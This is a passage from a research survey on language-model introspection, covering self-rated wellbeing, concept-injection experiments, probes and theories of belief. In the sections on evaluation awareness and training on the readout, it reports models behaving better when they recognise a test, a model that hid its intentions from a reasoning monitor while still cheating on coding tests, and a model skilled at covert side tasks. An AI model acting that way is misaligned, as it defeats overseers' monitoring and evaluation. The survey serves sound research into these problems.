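Another limitation is that the user's message in the next ordinary turn also changes the activations, so that turn is not an undisturbed state. The displacement of 3.1 therefore compares a rating question with an ordinary message. No reading could show the state at the start of a reply with no message before it.

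It's also unclear how far the results apply to much larger models. Neither the link with the earlier reading nor the match between ratings and their own probes improved reliably as models grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters. The displacement did shrink, by 0.28 standard deviations per doubling of size in the Llama family and 0.11 in Gemma. Models can sometimes detect a concept that researchers have added to their activations, but this does not guarantee that they can rate their own state accurately when asked.

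### Why the first version reached a different conclusion

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, was much more favourable to self-reports. It focused on Llama 3.2 3B and used 40 conversations on everyday topics. The ratings had rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 with the probe scores on the preceding reply, and in Llama 8B the correlations for wellbeing and interest reached 0.93 and 0.96. Martorell and Bianchi concluded that small models can introspect and that the ability can improve with size.

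Several changes to the design undermined this conclusion. The first version had no reading after the question, so it could not show that the question changed the state or that the rating followed the changed state more closely. It used the effect of steering as evidence that ratings depend on the state during the conversation, but steering separately before and after the question later showed that most of the effect came from the question onward. The first version also did not test whether each rating followed its own probe better than the other probes, and the current version found that ratings usually did not.

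The researchers also changed how they checked the probes. In the first version's comparison of model sizes, they left out two cases because steering moved the rating the wrong way, which they took as a possible sign of a bad probe. This is reasonable if the ratings are accurate, but the study was testing whether they are. Removing cases where the rating and the probe disagree also makes the remaining agreement look better. The current version checks the probes without using ratings and includes all 32 combinations of model and concept.

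These changes explain the new interpretation better than they explain why the correlations fell so far. For interest in Llama 8B, the figure fell from 0.96 to 0.11, although the two come from different statistics. The first version pooled all ten turns, and a shared drift over time can raise a pooled correlation. Drift can't be the whole explanation, though, because that version's correlations were between 0.26 and 0.65 on the first turn alone. The probes, the topics and the statistical model all changed between versions, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The two versions, from the same researchers a few months apart, give nearly opposite answers on whether Llama 8B can report its interest in a conversation.

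### Ratings in welfare assessments

Developers have used similar ratings on much larger models. In June 2026, Anthropic compared Claude's ratings of its own sentiment with emotion probe readings. Martorell and Bianchi point out that Anthropic read the activations after the question. Their results suggest that agreement between the ratings and the probes at that point would be weak evidence of the model's state before the interview.

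Introducing the conversation as an interview by Anthropic's model welfare team also changed the probe readings for Claude Mythos 5, which showed more joy and tranquility, and less sadness and fear, than when the same question came without the introduction. The introduction may have improved the model's state, or it may have made the model adopt a more cheerful manner that the probes also detect.

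Anthropic continued to use self-rated sentiment for Claude Mythos 5.1 and found that the model's ratings were in line with those of other recent models. Giving every model the same interview makes the ratings easier to compare. But if the interview moves all the models toward similar answers, it would partly explain why their ratings agree.

### When the model recognises a test

Recognising a test can change a model's conduct even if nobody asks about its feelings. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it takes a situation to be real and in 2% when it recognises a test. If it recognises the test in a share *p* of cases, the researcher will observe

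misbehaviour = (1 − p) × 10% + p × 2%

With *p* at 0.5, the observed rate is 6%. If a newer model behaves the same way but recognises 90% of tests, the rate falls to 2.8%. The newer model looks safer, although it behaves no differently in real use.

The size of this distortion depends on how often the model recognises a test and how much that recognition changes its behaviour. Developers have reported more about how often models recognise tests. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. If the two rates in the example were 10% and 9%, even perfect recognition would lower the observed rate by only one percentage point.

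Researchers can estimate the effect of evaluation awareness by steering a model away from it and checking whether the model's behavior changes. The experiments with random directions show that steering can change a model's answers even when the direction has no particular meaning, so this test needs a control. The result also depends on how the researchers found the direction for evaluation awareness. In Noël's experiments, that direction varied greatly with the wording of the prompts.

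### Training on the readout

A question stops affecting a model once the researcher removes it from the conversation, but training changes the model's weights and so affects every later measurement. If developers reward or penalise what a model reports, its reports may improve while the behaviour they are supposed to reveal does not.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text to see how the model is approaching a task. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on coding tasks, where it sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model read the reasoning for signs of cheating, and the researchers penalised the first model when the second found any. Under strong pressure from this penalty,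 the model learned to hide its intentions while continuing to cheat.

A developer who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the training had worked. Detecting the cheating required evidence that did not depend on the model's description of it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend against putting strong training pressure on written reasoning.

Models may also control their written reasoning even when no penalty has taught them to hide cheating. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling the contents of its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. The company treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

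Ratings of wellbeing can have the same problem. A developer could train a model to describe itself as content, and its ratings would probably rise whether or not anything else about its state had changed. Outsiders who can only ask the model questions could not tell whether anything else had.

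## Can a model report a state that researchers placed in it?

When a model's wellbeing rating disagrees with a probe, either could be wrong, because nobody knows the model's true wellbeing. *Concept injection* avoids this problem. Researchers add the direction for a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations and ask whether the model notices anything. They know the right answer because they created the state. The model has to describe its own activations, unlike a verbaliser, which describes another model's.

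### The procedure and the criteria

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, introduced the test on nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1. It works in four steps:

1. The researcher gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", records the activation just before the reply, and subtracts the average activation for 100 other words. The difference *v* is the direction for bread.
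2. In a new conversation, the researcher tells the model that some trials will include an injected "thought" and that the other half will be controls.
3. From just before the question until the end of the answer, software adds a multiple of *v* to the residual stream *h* at one layer: h′ = h + αv, where α is the strength.
4. The researcher asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

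Another model judged the answers. A trial counted as a success only if the tested model answered coherently, claimed to detect a thought and named the right concept. The claim also had to come no later than the concept word, because a model that has already written about bread could infer from its own text that something is wrong. In one example, the direction came from comparing text in capital letters with ordinary text. Opus 4.1 immediately reported an injected thought and linked it to loudness or shouting.

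Lindsey counts a report as introspective if it meets four criteria:

- *Accuracy*: the report is true.
- *Grounding*: the report depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different report. A model that has learned in training to call itself a transformer is accurate, but its statement is not grounded.
- *Internality*: the state influences the report inside the network and not through text the model has already written.
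- *Metacognitive representation*: the model represents the fact that it is in the state, instead of just turning the state into words.

The last criterion is the hardest to test. If researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love" and then ask what it is thinking about, it might begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" because of the stimulation. The report would be true and would depend on the injected state, even if the model had not recognised anything. Lindsey therefore asks a yes-or-no question first, since a tendency to say "love" does not lead directly to the word "yes". Lindsey regards this as indirect evidence and does not claim to have found the representation itself.

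### How often the best models succeeded

Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of layer and strength, so 20% is about ten successes. This figure is probably slightly too high because it is the best result from many combinations. None of the standard Claude models falsely reported a thought in 100 control trials, but the true rate of false reports could still be as high as about 3%.

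Opus 4.1 succeeded most often when Lindsey injected the concept at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. When he injected it in later layers, the model sometimes mentioned the concept without reporting an injected thought. Of the four strengths tested (1, 2, 4 and 8), 2 and 4 worked best, and very strong injections made the answers incoherent. Abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" worked better than other kinds of word. The model detected no random directions until they were as long as a concept direction at strength 8, and at that length it detected only nine in 100.

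### Why detections alone prove little

A model that always says "yes" would detect every injection. Researchers therefore need two figures: the *hit rate*, which is how often the model reports a thought when there is one, and the *false-alarm rate*, which is how often it reports one when there isn't. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, measured both for three versions of Gemma 3 27B:

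| Version | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, before any chat training | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% | −2.8 to −0.6 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 10.8% | 0% | 10.8 |
| Instruction-tuned model without its refusal direction | 63.8% | 7.3% | 56.5 |

The base model reports injected thoughts about four times as often as the instruction-tuned one, but its reports don't indicate whether a thought was actually injected. If half the trials contain an injection, about half of its "yes" answers are wrong. The instruction-tuned model misses most injections but is right whenever it reports one. Lindsey found a similar problem in Claude's base models, which had fairly high false-alarm rates and did no better than chance overall.

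However, a low false-alarm rate does not show how the model detects an injection. Control trials contain no injection, so any side effect of adding a direction could produce the same pattern of hits and no false alarms.

### A general push toward "yes"

Adding a direction might simply make a model less sure of its answers, which would produce more "yes" answers because the usual answer to the question is "no". *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found this effect in Llama 3.1 8B. The logit for "YES" minus the logit for "NO" was −3.96 without an injection, and a strong injection at the earliest layer raised it by 3.19 on average. If any rise counted as a detection, the model was 97.3% accurate.

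But the same injection raised the difference by 3.22 when the model was asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, or a similarly absurd question. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two increases had a correlation of 0.999. In this model, therefore, the apparent detection did not depend on the question. The model would usually still have answered "no" after the injection, since the difference rose by 3.19 from −3.96, to −0.77.

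Lindsey had run a similar control, asking Claude 20 unrelated questions whose answer is "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. But counting answers can miss a change in the logits. Suppose an injection adds 3 to the logit difference ("yes" minus "no") for every question. If the difference rises from −2 to 1, the answer becomes "yes", but if it rises from −8 to −5, the answer stays "no". *Introspection or entropy?*, a replication on 14 open-weight models, therefore recommends comparing logits. It attributes the shifts to how confident the model was in "yes" or "no" before the injection.

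In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) used controls closer to the original question. They injected concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, two very large open models, and asked Qwen whether *another* model had received an injected thought. At many layers, Qwen answered "yes" as often as it did when asked about itself. Even at a layer where the two questions gave different results, it reported feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time, and that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16.3% of the time. It reported injected thoughts in itself more often than either of these. A push toward "yes" therefore explains some of the detections in these models, but probably not all.

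Localisation tasks are better than yes-or-no questions at ruling out a general push toward "yes", because such a push cannot help a model choose between numbered options. Hahami and colleagues showed Llama ten sentences, injected a direction into the tokens of one and asked which it was. The model was right up to 88% of the time, against 10% for guessing. When two sentences received injections of different strengths, it picked the stronger one up to 83% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Both abilities disappeared when the injection came after roughly the first third of the layers. So the same small model that had shown no sign of introspection on the yes-or-no question could use information about where its activations had changed.

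### Detecting that something is there, but not what

Lindsey's success rate combines noticing an injection with naming the concept, and the two may have different causes. Injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to say "bread" in any context, so a model could notice that something was wrong and then name the right concept only because of this tendency.

Lederman and Mahowald tested 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of trials but named the right concept in only 1.3% to 13.9%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. A model with partial access to the concept would be expected to make near misses, such as "cake" for "bread". Even excluding "apple", the wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts, as if the models were falling back on typical nouns.

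In a second experiment, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's first reply in the conversation, which is normally "Ok," with the concept word, such as "Bread." This raised correct naming in Qwen by up to 17.7 points and detection by up to 11.4, and naming rose more than detection at every layer. The false-alarm rate stayed at zero even though the odd reply was visible in the conversation. Correct naming fell sharply when the injection stopped before the model began to answer.

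Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's well-known 1977 theory that people sense that something has happened in their minds and then make up a plausible account of what it was. On this view, a model's report that it has an injected thought may be genuine, but its description of the thought adds little. Lindsey also thought that noticing the thought was a more interesting result than describing it, since models often talk about a concept when researchers steer them toward it.

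There is some evidence that models retain information about which concept was injected, beyond the fact that something unusual happened. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected one of nine concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, stopped the injection, and then asked the model to pick the concept by number from a shuffled list. A tendency to say the concept word could not produce the right number. The logit lens, applied to a late layer, showed the right number 99.9% of the time for "programming", 89% for "death" and 86% for "truth", but never for "cats" or "bread". Overall, the readings gave 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17 (log₂ 9). This shows that the concept left a trace the model could match to the list. But Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that the trace may be left over from the injection, and the model detected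 injections no better than chance under the prompts that gave the most information.

### An alarm for anything unusual

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a test of introspection must meet two conditions. It must require *privileged access*, meaning that nobody could work out the answer from the input text alone. It must also require *second-order computation*, in which the model represents something about its own representations rather than merely using them. A model that classifies a review as positive reads its own activations in some sense, but nobody calls this introspection.

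Some earlier tests fail the privileged-access condition. In an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B saw sentences with labels derived from its own activations, then predicted the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that a probe given only the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, predicted one set of these labels at least as well. When they changed another set so that the labels no longer followed the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label. Another study sorted questions into three groups by how strongly Gemma 3 27B held on to its own knowledge when the prompt contradicted it. The model predicted a question's group correctly 48% of the time, while a probe that saw only two names, such as "Paris" and "Rome", was right 55% of the time.

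Detecting an injected concept requires privileged access, because the text is the same with or without the injection. But in Lindsey's test, every injection also makes the activations unusual, so a model that detects anything unusual would do equally well. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding trials without an injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's result, with many hits and very few false alarms, but they also often reported an injected thought in the "obsessed" trials.

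A model told to be obsessed with bread was not clearly wrong to report an injection, because the instruction does put bread into its activations and the only other answer was that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama was still close to chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B, which had largely reproduced Lindsey's result, also failed this test. These models' reports therefore don't show that they can tell a change to their activations from a strange prompt.

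Whether this rules out introspection depends on how introspection is defined. People can notice an intrusive thought without knowing where it came from, and Singh and colleagues agree that a genuine monitor might not know the source of what it detects. But they object that a much simpler device could pass the test. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeds a certain length would detect many injections without representing them as facts about itself. They conclude that accuracy alone cannot show whether a model is introspecting, and that researchers also need evidence about the mechanism.

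In another experiment, Lindsey injected a word such as "bread" while a model read an unrelated sentence. The model could repeat the sentence when asked, and could also name the injected word when asked what word it thought of. All the Claude models did this well above chance, so the injection does not simply make them misread the text.

In the other experiment, Lindsey forced the model's reply to be an unrelated word and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey injected the direction for that word into the activations of the preceding sentence, the model more often said it had intended the word, and made up a reason. Injecting the direction after the forced reply did not have this effect. The answer depended on the model's earlier activations, which is what grounding requires. But the model had not chosen the word, so anyone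 who can edit its activations can make it give a false account of its intentions.

### When a true report bypasses the state

An intervention can also cause a true report without the report depending on the state. Morris and Plunkett (2025) called this *causal bypassing*. For example, a drug might make people anxious and, through a separate effect on speech, make them say "I'm anxious". Their reports would be true and would stop if they stopped taking the drug, but the reports would not show that people can sense their own anxiety.

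Tests that ask the model to name the injected concept are very vulnerable to this problem, because injecting "bread" directly makes the word "bread" more likely. Tests that ask whether the model notices an injection can also be affected, though less obviously, since bread has nothing to do with the idea of having received an injection. If the injection makes the model tend to bring up bread, it may also make "yes, I detect a thought" more likely, because that is a convenient way to start a sentence about bread. The model would then say "yes" without having noticed anything.

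Lindsey tested this by changing the end of the prompt to ask for a concept of the model's choice if it detected nothing. If an injection made the model more likely to mention bread, it could do so after saying "no". Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of 50 injections. Macar and colleagues used a stricter version, which rewarded detection but penalised any mention of a concept. Their two models still detected injections at moderate rates with no false alarms. A greater tendency to mention the concept is therefore unlikely to explain most detections. Other bypasses remain possible, because nobody knows everything else that a concept direction changes.

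### What the model does with an injection

Macar and colleagues, a team that includes Lindsey, then looked for the mechanism. They first tried seven versions of the prompt on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B, and the effect survived some changes of wording but not others. The original prompt, one that offered the "concept of your choice" and one that told the model to be conservative all gave moderate hit rates and no false alarms. A rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma but not in Qwen. The hit rate fell and the false-alarm rate rose in two other versions, one that did not mention injections and one that hinted at what an injected thought might be like.

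They next tested whether detection comes from a single direction that pushes the model toward answering "yes". If it did, adding a vector and adding its opposite could not both cause detection, because one would push toward "yes" and the other toward "no". For each of 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma often detected, they took the difference between the two concept directions and injected both that difference and its opposite. In 23.3% of the pairs, both injections caused detection, so a single direction cannot fully explain detection.

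The researchers propose a two-stage mechanism. *Evidence carriers*, features soon after the injected layer, become more active as the injection gets stronger. They suppress *gate* features in later layers, which promote the answer "no" and are most active when nothing has been injected. When the researchers set the main gates in an injected run back to their values from a run without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from an injected run into a run without one, the model reported an injected thought up to 25.1% of the time. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, only some of which are related to the concept, and no small group of them is necessary.

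The ability appeared during *preference training*, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Macar and colleagues compared public versions of OLMo 3.1 32B from different stages of training. After ordinary training on example answers, the model's false-alarm rate was 11.5 points above its hit rate. After preference training, its hit rate was 9.8 points above its false-alarm rate. When they repeated the preference training themselves but shuffled the labels for better and worse answers, this advantage almost disappeared. The ability did not depend on any particular subject in the training data.

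This is good evidence that the reports are not just noise or a uniform push toward "yes". But we would also expect a general alarm to have a default "no" that many kinds of disturbance can switch off, so finding this mechanism does not resolve Singh and colleagues' objection. Macar and colleagues found the features with *transcoders*, networks similar to sparse autoencoders that approximate part of the model, and a different set of learned features might divide up the process differently.

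Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, avoided this approximation by studying the model's own attention heads. Their prompt listed ten labelled words. They injected a concept into one word or none, and the model had to give that word's label or answer "none". They read only the scores for the first token of the answer, so the model's own text could not influence the result and they did not need a judge.

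In small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, Zou and colleagues found 32 "gate heads" that influence whether the model reports any change, and one or two "router heads" that influence which word it picks. They then combined the gate heads' output from a run with an injection at one word with the router heads' output from a run with an injection at another. The models named the router heads' word in 38–40% of trials and the gate heads' word in 3–5%. As in the other studies, noticing a change is partly separate from identifying it. Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly is a form of introspection rather than an alternative to it, provided the report is grounded and internal and does not simply translate the state into words.

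Their accuracy figures depend heavily on how the answer options were labelled. Gemma picked the right word in 84% of trials when the labels were digits in order, but in only 39% when they were number words in random order. When nothing was injected, Llama correctly answered "none" in 97% of trials with letters in order, but in only 13% with digits in random order. Zou and colleagues also kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, so typical concepts would give lower scores.

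### How the prompt changes the answer

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues show most clearly how much the result depends on the prompt. They injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the opening messages of a conversation, then stopped the injection before asking about it. The model could therefore answer correctly only by retrieving information about the injection from its activations for those earlier tokens.

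With a plain description of the experiment, the injection raised the average probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. A researcher reading the answers would have concluded that the model detects nothing. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document that explained how a transformer could use its earlier activations and included the summary of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%.

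The effect cannot come only from encouraging the model to say "yes", because the false-alarm rate barely moved. But the document's content doesn't fully explain it either. The researchers combined four descriptions of the experiment with five documents, or no document, and measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the hit rate and the rate of correct "no" answers and is 50% by chance.

| Description of the experiment | Added document | Balanced accuracy |
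|---|---|---|
| Correct: a concept injected into activations | None | 50% |
| Correct | Case for AI introspection | 70% |
| Incorrect: a change to the model's weights | Case for AI introspection | 84% |
| Vague: "something" makes a concept more salient | None | 68% |
| Vague | Meaningless filler text | 84% |

The document worked better with a false description than with a true one. When the question was vague, filler text helped as much as the case for introspection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues point out that the vague question, which asks whether a concept seems salient, may be easier to answer without introspection, because the injection does make the concept salient. The effect also differed between models. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. These results vary too much for a single figure to describe a model's ability to introspect.

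They also used the logit lens to follow the answer through the layers. Injected and ordinary conversations began to differ around layer 48 of 64. The gap was largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100%, and it shrank abruptly in the last two or three layers. The model could therefore answer "no" even when its middle layers contained a signal of the injection. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in trials where their models answered "no". The ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, and it fell again in the late layers. The injection lowered this ratio for unrelated questions with the answer "no", so it did not make "yes" more likely in general.

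The readings show that information about the injection gets further through the model than the written answers suggest, so a study that relies only on those answers could miss it. They don't show that the models know about the injection and hide it, because a high score for "yes" in a middle layer could be an intermediate step that later layers correct.

### A probe and an answer from the same trial

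In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) compared what a probe could find with what the model could report. They showed OLMo 3 32B nine sentences, injected a direction into its activations for one of them, and asked which sentence had changed. On the same trials, a linear probe predicted the sentence from the model's activation just before it answered. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

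| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, the probe could recover the information almost perfectly, but the model could not report it. By the end of training the model could, without any chat training. Macar and colleagues found that base models fail, but they asked a yes-or-no question, so the two results don't contradict each other. A base model may be able to choose the right sentence if the prompt establishes that one has changed, but have no reliable default answer otherwise.

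The study also makes localisation look less impressive. Before any training, the probe was already right 37.2% of the time. In other networks with random weights, a probe could still locate the strongest injections above chance after another 256 tokens of text. A change to one sentence thus leaves a trace through ordinary attention, and a model that reports the location may only have learned to detect this trace. This would be a true, grounded report of one fact about its activations, but it would not suggest that the model could explain its reasoning.

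The gap in accuracy between the probe and the model's answers depends on where researchers inject the state. In the released model, injecting at an early layer instead of the first one lowered the accuracy of the answers from 89.6% to 37.7%. The comparison also favours the probe, which learned from 288 labelled examples while the model saw none. Rubin and colleagues chose the main setting because it gave the most accurate answers in the released model, and the injection was four times as large as a typical activation. A wide gap at one setting is therefore not enough to show that a model is unable or unwilling to report what a probe can find.

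### Trained denials and failed replications

Part of the gap may come from how developers train models to talk about themselves. Macar and colleagues suspected that chat training teaches models to deny having thoughts. In Gemma, removing the activation direction associated with refusing requests raised the hit rate from 10.8% to 63.8%. Training models on answers that affirmed having thoughts and internal states also made them detect more injections.

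Removing the refusal direction may have worked partly by lowering the model's threshold for saying "yes", since false alarms also rose, from 0% to 7.3%. A trained denial hides detections that the model could otherwise report, but it also makes it easy to avoid all false alarms on control trials. In line with this, Lindsey's comparison of Claude models found that versions Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals sometimes had a high false-alarm rate, although three still had clearly more hits than false alarms.

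Replications on the same model can produce conflicting results. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes by Lindsey's criteria in 400 injection trials and no false alarms in 80 control trials. With weak injections, the model wrote coherent text that didn't mention the concept. Injections strong enough to make the concept appear also made the text incoherent. But Lederman and Mahowald found that the same model detected up to 31.7% of injections and correctly named up to 12.9%.

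Lederman and Mahowald's scoring may explain much of the difference. They left incoherent answers out of their percentages and accepted settings in which as few as 5% of answers were coherent. They also chose the strengths partly because detection was high at those levels. These choices are reasonable for studying how detection works, since a garbled answer isn't evidence either way, but they give a much higher figure than counting successes among all trials would.

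In *LLM Introspection* (Eleos AI, December 2026), Shiller reran the existing experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller compared accurate reports with the models' tendency to deny having mental states because they are AIs, and tested how much of the evidence could be explained without introspection. The results were messy, and other explanations could account for much of what looks like introspection. Shiller thinks the results generally weaken the case for introspection, assuming that we shouldn't expect current training to produce it by default.

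Shiller considers the question open because the most plausible candidates are proprietary models that outsiders cannot test directly. If similar results in open models have simpler explanations, Shiller argues, researchers with access to the proprietary models must show that theirs are different. In the original study, Lindsey did not compare logits on control questions or ask Claude to distinguish an injection from a manipulated prompt. Anthropic could run both tests.

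## Does the measured state exist apart from the measurement?

In concept-injection experiments, researchers know what state a model is in because they created that state. They don't know a model's beliefs, preferences or moods in this way. If two measurements of a mood disagree, one of them may be wrong, but the model may also have had no definite mood until somebody asked. Philosophers and psychologists have long debated whether this happens in people, and their positions lead to different tests for language models.

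### States that carry information and can be wrong

Realists hold that a model represents something only if an internal state does the representing, whether or not anybody measures it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

- *Information*: the pattern carries information about the property.
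- *Use*: the model uses this information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: the pattern could, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly.

Probing tests the first criterion, and removing what the probe found tests the second. The third criterion is that a state can be wrong, because representations should explain a model's failures as well as its successes. Suppose a model rejects the grammatical sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. This explains the error only if the model has a state that represents "verb" and is wrong in this case. Harding tests for this by correcting the activation and checking whether the model then does better.

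Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, explains why philosophers increasingly combine information with use to explain what a state represents. Information concerns what causes the state, which works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Considering how the state is used, meaning what it causes, handles those concepts better but often leaves several interpretations open. One experiment combined the two approaches. Researchers used a probe to read the positions of tiles on an Othello board from a network's activations. When they changed the activations to represent a white tile instead of a black one, the network made moves that suited the altered board.

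Other states look less complete. Researchers edited a model so that its output located the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But given the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit changed something narrower than a person's belief about where the tower is.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, requires a representation to support robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that persists when circumstances change slightly. The behaviour doesn't have to succeed. For example, someone who always reads a map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, but they are still using the map.

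A belief has to meet stricter conditions than a representation of grammar. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: the state is mostly right about things the model should know.
- *Coherence*: a model that represents a sentence as true represents its negation as false, and rewording the sentence makes no difference.
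- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading the state works for different subjects.
- *Use*: the state guides the model's output in the way a belief would.

A probe can be accurate without detecting what a model believes, because many other properties coincide with truth on any usable set of examples. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that scored over 80% on common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". It is also hard to test whether the model uses what the probe detects, because that use depends on the model's goals. An honest model would use true beliefs to inform people and a dishonest one would use them to deceive people, so a researcher who doesn't know the model's goal can't predict how a belief should affect its behavior.

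Herrmann and Levinstein's realism is partly practical. They accept that a model might track truth piecemeal, in ways that differ by topic, but they don't think it useful to call this a single representation of truth. If no state meets their conditions for belief reasonably well, they would rather not attribute beliefs to the model.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that a state could meet all four conditions without being a belief. People sometimes *accept* a claim for a practical purpose, as a lawyer might accept that a client is innocent for the length of a trial. Like belief, acceptance guides behaviour and has to be fairly coherent. The main difference is that acceptance changes with the practical stakes, while belief should respond to evidence. Current probes are too coarse to detect this difference, so they argue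 that researchers also need to observe the model's behaviour in many contexts.

### Beliefs as patterns in behaviour

*Interpretationists* go further and hold that having a belief is just behaving in a way that the belief would explain. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote in 1981 that a system whose behaviour we can predict well by treating it as rational "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Goldstein and Lederman (2025), quoted in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), apply a similar definition to language models. They hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

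*AI Wellbeing* gives the example of a software agent, built on a language model, whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. If the agent tends to do whatever would make the party a success, given what it has observed, an interpretationist can say it wants the party to succeed. As Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, this does not require any particular internal state to correspond to the desire.

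For an interpretationist, a belief is a fact about how the model would respond to many different questions, so a failed probe is weaker evidence against a belief than it is for a realist. The belief also exists apart from any single measurement, because one answer is only a sample of those responses.

The obvious difficulty is deciding how good the predictions must be. Another, according to Herrmann and Levinstein, is that the usual ways of inferring beliefs from behaviour don't transfer well to language models. Economists can pay people for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive the money and might not care about it. However, researchers can inspect a model's activations far more thoroughly than they can a person's brain, and an interpreter can use this evidence. Chalmers contrasts Donald Davidson, who in 1973 restricted the interpreter to behaviour, with David Lewis, who allowed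 the interpreter to use all the physical facts about a person.

### Answers made when the question is asked

*Constructivists* hold that some answers do not exist until someone asks for them. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that this is often true of human preferences. One of the main pieces of evidence is that many people choose a high chance of a small prize over a low chance of a large one, but put a higher price on the second bet when they have to name a selling price for each. A single fixed ranking could not produce both results, so at least one of the two procedures must have helped to create the preference it seemed to measure.

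Language models often seem to construct their self-reports when they are questioned. In Tagliabue and Dung's experiments, Claude models' wellbeing scores changed when the models had to answer in a code block. Martorell and Bianchi found that steering a small model before a rating question barely affected most of its ratings, while steering it from the question onward changed them. A constructivist would say there was no earlier rating for the model to report.

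Friedman and Duede also mention the possibility that beliefs are fragmented. A person or a model might have several incompatible beliefs, and each context might bring out a different one. The answers would then change with the context even though each reflected a belief that was already there.

A language model literally constructs every answer, because it computes its activations afresh from each prompt, but its answers aren't necessarily arbitrary. Someone who has never multiplied 17 by 24 has no stored answer, yet they will get 408 whenever they do it correctly, whether the question is about floor tiles or bus fares. For most purposes, a model's answer doesn't need to have existed beforehand, as long as the model reaches the same one when asked in different ways.

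### Equally accurate instruments that disagree

A more accurate instrument may not settle whether the measured state exists apart from the measurement. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (Žliobaitė, 2026) explains that when an instrument learns what to measure from data, as a probe does, several learned functions can fit the data equally well and still give different measurements.

Suppose two thermometers are calibrated from examples. The first reads one degree too high in cold weather and one degree too low in hot weather, and the second does the reverse. Both have an average absolute error of one degree, but they disagree by two degrees, and the direction of the disagreement depends on the temperature. Žliobaitė points out that scientists treat this kind of disagreement as a failure of measurement, not as noise.

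Žliobaitė therefore proposes testing for *measurement stability*. A measurement is stable if any two legitimate versions of the instrument, m₁ and m₂, give approximately the same result for every observation *o* in every relevant context *c*:

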